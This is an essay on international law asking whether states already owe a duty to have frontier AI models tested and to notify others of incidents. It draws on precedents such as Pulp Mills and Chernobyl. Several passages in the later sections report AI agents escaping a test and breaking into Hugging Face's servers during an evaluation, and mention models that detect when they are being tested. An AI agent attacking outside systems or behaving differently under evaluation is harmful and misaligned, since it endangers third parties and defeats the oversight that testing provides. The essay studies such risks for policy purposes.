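Refusals and repeals are harder to find than laws, since a government that decides against a rule often leaves no text to collect. The United States did leave a text when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. President Biden had issued the order in October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government, including the results of safety tests. A survey from 2024 would have listed this federal reporting requirement, and a survey of only current texts would omit it. Neither would show that a government with leading developers on its territory had imposed such a requirement and then dropped it, which is the most important fact for custom.

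Chatham House, a London think tank, provides further contrary evidence. It finds that the EU's ability to set standards that others copy "has yet to materialize in AI", and that some of the countries expected to follow have turned away from hard regulation altogether. A comparison of frontier AI laws would leave those countries out. CSIS usefully includes at least one failed bill, the vetoed S.B. 1047, so readers can see that the later bills dropped a duty to build in a full shutdown.

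### Texts with the same drafters

CSIS argues that the nine similar texts were not developed independently, and calls the process "coevolution". If so, their similarity is weaker evidence of a norm than nine separate conclusions would be. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that California's governor had commissioned. Many of the same civil society organisations worked on both sides of the Atlantic, sometimes with money from the same donors, and largely the same companies commented everywhere. The American computing threshold also comes from a single source, Biden's revoked order.

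Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently, because those that had copied a neighbour shouldn't count as separate evidence. Similarly, anyone who argues that legislatures all require testing because it is an obvious precaution has to show how many of them arrived at the idea independently.

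Copying is less of a problem for a claim of custom. In *The Scotia*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted maritime states' acceptance of rules drafted by Britain as evidence of custom, because each government had agreed to be bound. A legislature that copies a testing law has also made its own decision. But shared drafters could explain the similarity without any belief in an international duty, since the same experts and companies would have produced similar texts with or without that belief.

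### Twenty invented states

An imaginary world of 20 states shows how far these choices can move a result. Suppose that on the day of the survey:

- two states have laws in force that require developers to test before release
- three have bills that would require it
- four run voluntary testing programmes or publish guidelines
- one has no official text, but its largest AI company has a testing policy
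- three have AI laws that don't mention testing
- one has repealed its testing law
- six have nothing

One researcher searches for texts on testing, finds current ones in ten states, and reports that all ten support the measure. A second counts the same texts but starts from a list of all 20 states, and finds 50 percent support. A third uses the full list but counts only laws in force, and finds 10 percent support.

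| States in the survey | Counting any current text on testing | Counting only laws in force |
|---|---|---|
| The ten states with such a text | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All 20 states | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The right figure depends on the claim and may not be the lowest. For a claim that governments politically expect developers to test, the four official programmes are also relevant, so the count would be six of 20, or 30 percent. For a claim that states must require testing, the laws in force are the natural place to start. If only four of the 20 states host frontier developers and one of those four has a testing law, the rate among the states most involved would be one in four, which a lawyer would also want to know.

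None of these percentages measures opinio juris, which would need separate evidence even if all 20 states had testing laws.

### Courts don't sample carefully either

Researchers on AI policy might fairly reply that courts hold themselves to a lower standard. In *Customary International Law: How Do Courts Do It?* (2016), Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati found that the international courts they studied seldom carried out the wide survey of practice that the doctrine calls for, and relied heavily on written sources such as treaties and earlier judgments. Stefan Talmon was more critical of the International Court of Justice in *Determining Customary International Law* (2015). The Court sometimes infers a rule from practice or deduces one from a general principle, but in Talmon's view it mostly just asserts the rules it applies.

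That doesn't excuse a selective survey. A judgment binds the parties even if its method was poor, and later courts will cite it. A think tank has no such authority, so its conclusion is only as good as its evidence. Talmon's finding is a reason for more care, because a court that doesn't collect practice itself may rely on whatever compilation the parties submit. In *Jurisdictional Immunities*, the Court did examine the statutes on Italy's list one by one, and it had German evidence to weigh against them. If Germany had been less well prepared, the Court might have accepted the nine out of ten.

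Good surveys are rare partly because the practice of 193 states is recorded in many languages, across thousands of documents that nobody has indexed. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis have tested large language models as a way to collect it. A model can search a foreign gazette for AI laws in minutes, but it may invent a source, favour countries that publish in English, or repeat the error about Brazil if enough websites contain it. It is safer to use a model to find candidate documents and have a person open each one and check the passage before counting it.

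### A sounder survey

A researcher who wants to know whether states must require pre-deployment testing should fix the list of states before looking at any laws. The simplest sampling frame is all 193 UN members, with one entry for the EU's rules and a note of which members they cover. A second, shorter frame could contain the states that host a developer of a model above a stated computing threshold. The researcher should report results for both frames side by side. The Tony Blair Institute counts more than 37 countries that have proposed legal frameworks on AI, but a sample drawn from that list would leave out every government that chose not to propose one.

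Existing databases have a similar problem. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) warns of coverage gaps and reporting biases in its global database of AI policies, because some countries and organisations publish less than others. The coding should therefore distinguish states that were searched and have no such rule from states where we couldn't find out, and readers should be told how many states are in the second group.

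The researcher should also write down what counts as support before reading the texts, and preferably publish those rules. For a norm on testing, each entry needs at least the organ that acted, the legal force, the date it took effect, who must test, for which risks, and whether the test must come before release. Another column should quote any reference to international law in the government's stated reasons. Most of those cells will be empty, which is itself a finding. If an awkward case forces a change of rules halfway through, the researcher has to recode the earlier states as well.

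Researchers need to search separately for contrary cases, such as vetoes, repeals, expired bills, reservations and speeches against a measure, with about as much effort as they put into finding the laws. Such a search would find both India's withdrawn permission requirement and Biden's revoked order.

Two people should then code every state without seeing each other's answers. When most states have no testing law, the coders' rate of agreement can make the survey look more reliable than it is. Suppose each coder marks four of 20 states as requiring tests, and they agree on 18 states, or 90 percent. Two people who each assigned four marks at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 for the marked states, plus 0.8 × 0.8 for the others). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about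 0.69, which is decent but well short of perfect. The survey should discuss each of the two disputed states in a paragraph, since they probably show where the rule is unclear.

Finally, every result needs a date. Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten's *How Does Customary International Law Change?* (2015) tracks how countries moved over time from absolute to restricted immunity for foreign states, so dated coding is feasible for a real customary rule. It should be easier for frontier AI in one respect, because the oldest relevant laws are only a few years old.

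All this work takes months, but a policy paper may be due in weeks. A smaller study can still be honest if it states which sources it considered and limits its claims to what they support. For example, it doesn't need to survey 193 countries to claim that three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

### Looking for a norm among its first adopters

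One objection is that no young norm could pass such a test. Most states haven't had to think about frontier models yet, so a count across 193 countries will obscure the few that have. Anyone surveying the world in late 1945 would have found few countries besides the United States claiming the resources of the continental shelf, and could easily have missed the start of a rule that became law.

Early adopters are the right states to study to learn what a new rule might contain and why governments want it. They deserve extra attention when they are also the states most involved in the activity the rule would cover. A norm may be forming even if adoption is low in 2026.

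But early adopters alone can't show that a norm is emerging. In 1947, soon after Truman's proclamation, Chile and Peru claimed control over the sea out to 200 miles. A survey of only the governments that had made each claim would have found complete support for it. Many other governments copied the American claim to the continental shelf, while the United States and Britain protested against the 200-mile claims. Those protests were a good guide to the law in 1950, but by 1990 states had accepted a more limited 200-mile zone for economic purposes.

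For an emerging norm, the direction of change matters more than a single total. The number of states under a binding duty to have frontier models evaluated for catastrophic risks rose from zero in July 2025 to 27 that August, when the EU's rules took effect, and to 28 in January 2026 if South Korea's Act is read generously. This growth is real, but it came from two decisions to legislate, one by the EU and one by South Korea. The next count will show whether Brazil's bill has become law or Congress has adopted a federal duty, and it should also show whether South Korea has repealed its Act or failed to enforce it. A researcher who expects the norm to spread could also predict which governments will adopt it next and by when, then check that prediction against a later count.

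## Whether existing duties to prevent harm already require these measures

A government could owe other states a duty to have frontier models tested even if no country had a testing law. States already have to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm abroad. If releasing an untested model risks such harm, the duty to test doesn't depend on proving a new custom on AI, and it matters much less that testing is legally required in at most 28 states. But this argument deduces a specific duty from a general one, and the International Law Commission accepts that method only with caution.

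### The no-harm rule

Lawyers usually trace the rule to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. It reasoned that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

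The 1949 *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

States owe due diligence, which means they must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but don't have to guarantee that none will occur. If a model causes a disaster abroad, that doesn't by itself prove that the developer's home state broke the law, because the state may have made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

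### What reasonable care involves

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change gives the fullest recent account of due diligence. Advisory opinions aren't binding, as Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes, but they offer authoritative guidance. The opinion was unanimous, which had happened only four times before, according to the American Society of International Law.

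A state's duty to prevent harm arises only if there is a risk of significant harm. The International Court of Justice considers probability and severity together. If a government's evaluators find that a model about to go on sale would help a novice make a dangerous virus, the risk of an epidemic can therefore count even if an epidemic is unlikely. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm, which aren't a treaty, expressly include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

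The government must also have been able to foresee the harm. In this example it could, because its own evaluators had warned it of the risk. A government that has never examined a model might not foresee the harm, but it can't rely entirely on ignorance, because the Court lists risk assessment as part of diligence.

A state's duty to prevent harm depends on its capacity. For example, a country with no evaluators can't run the classified tests of cyber capability that the United States can. But capacity is only a limited excuse. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, since companies might otherwise set up wherever the rules were weakest. By that reasoning, a country that invited a frontier developer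 to move there couldn't easily excuse itself by saying it had no experts.

The standard also becomes stricter as danger and knowledge increase. The Chamber observed that precautions sufficient today may become insufficient as science or technology advances, and that mining calls for more care than prospecting. The 2025 opinion also ties the care required to the risk. A government that could reasonably take no action on chatbots in 2022 may therefore have to do more about the models of 2026.

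In *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on their shared river, the International Court of Justice (2010) held that diligence requires states both to adopt rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them and monitoring private operators. South Korea's grace period on fines would be relevant to this duty if it meant that nobody was monitoring compliance.

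In the example, the government would therefore have to do something about the model. It might delay the release, insist on safeguards or restrict access, but the duty wouldn't require any particular measure.

### Laws and frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

A court that applies due diligence has to decide which precautions were reasonably available. National laws and company frameworks are much better evidence of that than of customary international law. The UK's voluntary testing, for example, shows what a government with similar resources could do, but it is little evidence of whether the UK believes it is legally bound to test.

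Company frameworks are relevant because they are evidence of which measures are feasible and what they cost, even if they don't create customary international law. Domestic courts similarly use industry practice to help judge whether a firm was careless.

Political declarations can show what governments knew. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China and 26 other countries recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, so none of them could now easily claim that such harm was unforeseeable.

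The seabed opinion is also relevant to voluntary testing. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state can't meet its duties just by signing a contract with the mining company. The state must also adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, partly because outsiders can't readily check a private contract. Outsiders can't readily check the American agreements with developers or the unpublished White House framework either. But the Chamber was interpreting a treaty that expressly calls for laws and regulations, and no treaty in force does so for frontier AI.

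A state can often choose between several reasonable precautions, so evidence that one is available doesn't prove that it is obligatory. Nor does one government's demanding rule become the minimum for other states. The EU's requirements for systemic risk show what a large regulator can do, but a tribunal might still accept much lighter measures from another state.

### Harm done by software

*Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion both concern the environment, and the Commission's 2001 draft articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". That would probably include an epidemic that began with instructions from a model, but it might not include stolen data or a disabled payment system.

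States disagree about whether the duty applies to cyber operations. Under one of the eleven voluntary cyber norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. France, the Netherlands and Japan regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation. The United States wrote in a 2021 submission to the United Nations that it had not found the practice and opinio juris to support a general obligation of due diligence. Unlike the American speeches against regulating AI, this is a considered legal position, and it concerns the duty from which this argument starts. The position is in tension with *Trail Smelter*, in which the United States was the injured state.

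*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow the development and deployment of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on their territory. According to the essay, this duty covers harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to governments, whether the agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. The essay recommends rigorous testing before and after deployment, but as good policy rather than an existing legal requirement.

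The essay also identifies two obstacles to holding a state responsible: an agent's acts aren't directly attributable to a state, and its behaviour may be unpredictable. The first matters less than it seems, because due diligence concerns the state's own failure to supervise. Canada was held responsible for damage from the Trail smelter even though a private company ran it.

Unpredictability is a more serious problem, though it diminishes with experience. Before July 2026, a government might have argued that it couldn't foresee agents escaping a test and breaking into another company's servers. That argument would be much harder to make after the Hugging Face breach, because a government can know that a badly contained agent may attack a server even if it can't predict which one.

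### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the most ambitious version of the case. They argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI development because it might lead to human extinction. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. The probability that AI causes human extinction is uncertain but above zero.
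2. The precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, is a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment.
3. The principle requires states to act, and doesn't merely permit it.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
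5. Interpreted with precaution, that right also covers grave threats whose likelihood is unknown.

The status of the precautionary principle is disputed, as the article's footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only "a trend" towards making it customary. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and added that such principles aren't standalone obligations within the climate treaties. Druzin and colleagues rely on Judge Cançado Trindade for their strongest reading, but in his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills* he complained that the Court had mentioned general principles only in passing.

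The Chamber also linked precaution to due diligence, holding that a state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Precaution can therefore make an existing duty stricter, even if it can't create one.

Extending the precautionary principle from pollution to AI is also contested. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and to European courts that have applied the principle to public health. They also cite Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that the principle was restricted to the environment in general international law. The extension is easier to defend for a model that could help cause an epidemic than for one that breaks into computers, because the health precedents concern disease.

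Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may only permit action rather than require it. The usual wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This removes one excuse for delay but doesn't specify what a state must do. On the weaker reading, which the article also sets out, precaution helps a government defend restrictions it has chosen. The EU could invoke it if a trading partner challenged its testing rules as scientifically unfounded, but no one could use it to make another government adopt those rules.

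Druzin and colleagues also consider reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to fully understand a product's potential harms before selling it. Nobody fully understands a frontier model, so this rule would block almost every release. They concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach.

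### A risk that nobody can quantify

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey result measured how many of them considered such a disaster possible, but not how probable it is.

A legal duty to prevent harm should require more than a nonzero probability of that harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, so if any probability were enough, anyone who could imagine a route to extinction could claim that states must regulate against it. The Chamber's test of plausible indications is better because it requires some evidence. The climate opinion doesn't support a lower threshold either, because the Court set its "stringent" standard after finding that science had indisputably established the risk of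 climate change. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction.

Critics of regulation add that the benefits of AI are more certain than its dangers. Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. For example, delaying a model that would have helped find a new antibiotic could also lead to deaths. But Sunstein accepts a role for precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and thinks regulators should choose the cheapest effective measure. Testing does well by that standard because it costs far less than a ban and helps show whether anything stricter is necessary.

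The argument would be stronger if it relied less on extinction. The Hugging Face breach and the biological risks that developers couldn't rule out in their own tests are already plausible indications of serious harm, and a government can accept them without taking a view on superintelligence.

### The limits of the right to life

Human rights law is attractive here because it has bodies that hear complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if those threats haven't killed anyone yet. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as operating waste sites and reservoirs.

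The cases give limited support to the claim that existing duties already require these measures. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, though it did find violations of other rights. The European cases on waste and reservoirs involved a particular site and people who lived near it, whereas a frontier model could endanger almost anyone.

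It is also unclear how far these duties extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible for significant environmental harm to people outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court refused to let young people in Portugal bring climate claims against 32 other countries. The United States has long maintained that the civil and political rights treaty doesn't apply outside its territory, and China has signed that treaty without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law. Even if they are right, individuals can't bring complaints to the Committee against either country, so the promised forum is unavailable for the states with the most leading developers.

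If all five premises held, states would have to regulate AI development in some way. The article leaves the form of regulation to later work, so its argument still wouldn't show that states must require a particular test.

### Testing and environmental impact assessment

*Pulp Mills* is the best precedent for deriving a testing duty from due diligence. Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state planning works liable to affect the river must assess their potential effects to meet its duty of due diligence. It added that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where an industrial activity risks significant harm across a border.

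The assessment closely resembles pre-deployment testing in several ways. It must come before the project begins, and monitoring must continue while the project operates. The operator can do much of the work under government supervision. The Court also let each state decide what the assessment must contain, in view of the project's size and likely effects, so differences between European and Korean testing rules wouldn't rule out a shared duty to assess.

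A state can't use its domestic law to excuse skipping an environmental impact assessment that international law requires. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river bordering Nicaragua without one. The Court rejected Costa Rica's argument that its own law allowed an exemption in emergencies. Nicaragua won on this point even though it hadn't proved that the road caused significant harm. Under a similar duty to assess AI models, another state could complain before a catastrophe happened.

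However, the Court recognised the duty after states had widely adopted the practice. By 2010 well over a hundred countries had laws on environmental impact assessment, and the Court referred to a practice that had "gained so much acceptance among States". Testing frontier models has far less support among states. The deduction was also easier in *Pulp Mills* because a treaty already required the two countries to protect the river, and both agreed that an assessment was necessary but disagreed about what it had to contain.

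The risks of an AI model are also harder to measure than the pollution of a river. Engineers can take measurements before and after a mill opens, while evaluators have to infer what a model might do for millions of users, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Even with a river, the Court was reluctant to choose between methods, and saw no need to decide between Argentina's three-dimensional model of the current and the mill owner's two-dimensional one. It would probably be at least as reluctant to choose between two tests of whether an AI model can help make a pathogen.

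The comparison also suggests that testing a model at release may be too late. A mill can pollute only once it operates, but a model can do harm while it is still being tested, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A duty to prevent harm would apply whenever the danger arises, including when a company uses a model internally. In that respect it could require more than the EU AI Act, which on Huijts's reading generally doesn't cover internal research models.

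### Incident notices and Chernobyl

*Corfu Channel* already supports a narrow duty to warn. Albania knew of a specific danger to approaching ships and had time to alert them. A government would be in quite a similar position if it knew that someone was about to use stolen model weights to attack another country's hospitals. The Commission's 2001 draft articles would require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, and the climate opinion lists notifying other states, "as appropriate", as an element of diligence.

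*Pulp Mills* offers only limited support for a duty to report accidents, because it concerned notice of a planned project. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly through their river commission, and McIntyre's *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* explains that the Court linked such notice to due diligence. Warning a neighbour before building a mill is closer to sharing test results before releasing a model than to reporting an accident.

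Nuclear accidents are a better comparison. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that an accident may affect. The treaty specifies the facilities it covers and the information a notice must contain.

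The parallel with AI holds where one government learns of a danger to another country and has reasons to keep quiet. The convention also shows that a duty to notify can be useful without a deadline in hours, since it requires notice "forthwith". It refers to a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, without setting a radiation level.

Reactors are easier to monitor than models, though. Governments license or own reactors, and other countries can detect a radioactive cloud with their own instruments. A government may not know that someone has copied a model's weights unless the developer tells it. After the Hugging Face breach, even the developer took days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

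A state can't warn others of incidents it doesn't know about, so due diligence could require it to arrange for developers to report the most dangerous ones, for example through a national reporting law. But the International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* that control over territory doesn't by itself prove that a state knows what happens there. The argument for such a duty would therefore be strongest where a government knew that serious incidents were likely but had not arranged any way to learn of them.

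The notification treaty that states wrote after Chernobyl doesn't settle whether they already had a general duty to notify. No government took the Soviet Union to an international court over its silence, so no such court ruled on the question. The treaty makes notification of nuclear weapons accidents optional, and governments might well want a similar exception for military AI.

### What a state could demand from another

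If the no-harm rule covers AI, it would support fairly modest demands:

| | Testing | Incident notices |
|---|---|---|
| What the duty could require | Some assessment of plausible, severe risks to other countries, and a reasonable response to the result | A warning to a country in serious danger, in time for it to act |
| What it wouldn't settle | The method, the evaluator, the computing threshold and the pass mark | The number of hours, the form of the notice and whether to report near misses |
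| The main obstacle | Few states require testing, and the science is unsettled | The government may not know about the incident |

The United States would have a reasonable defence against a claim that it had neglected testing. It could point to the federal agreements with developers, the June 2026 order, the state laws and its use of export controls to stop two models. A complaining state could answer that developers may refuse to take part, and that the order's tests cover only cyber capability. A tribunal might find fault with a particular omission, especially if officials had ignored a warning, but it probably wouldn't find a breach just because Congress hadn't passed a testing law.

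No court is likely to hear such a case soon. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could usually sue either one only with its consent or under a treaty that allowed the suit. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion without either country's consent, as it did on climate change. It would be most useful to ask whether due diligence requires states to have dangerous models assessed and to warn others of serious incidents, because governments would then have to tell the Court in writing what they think the law is.
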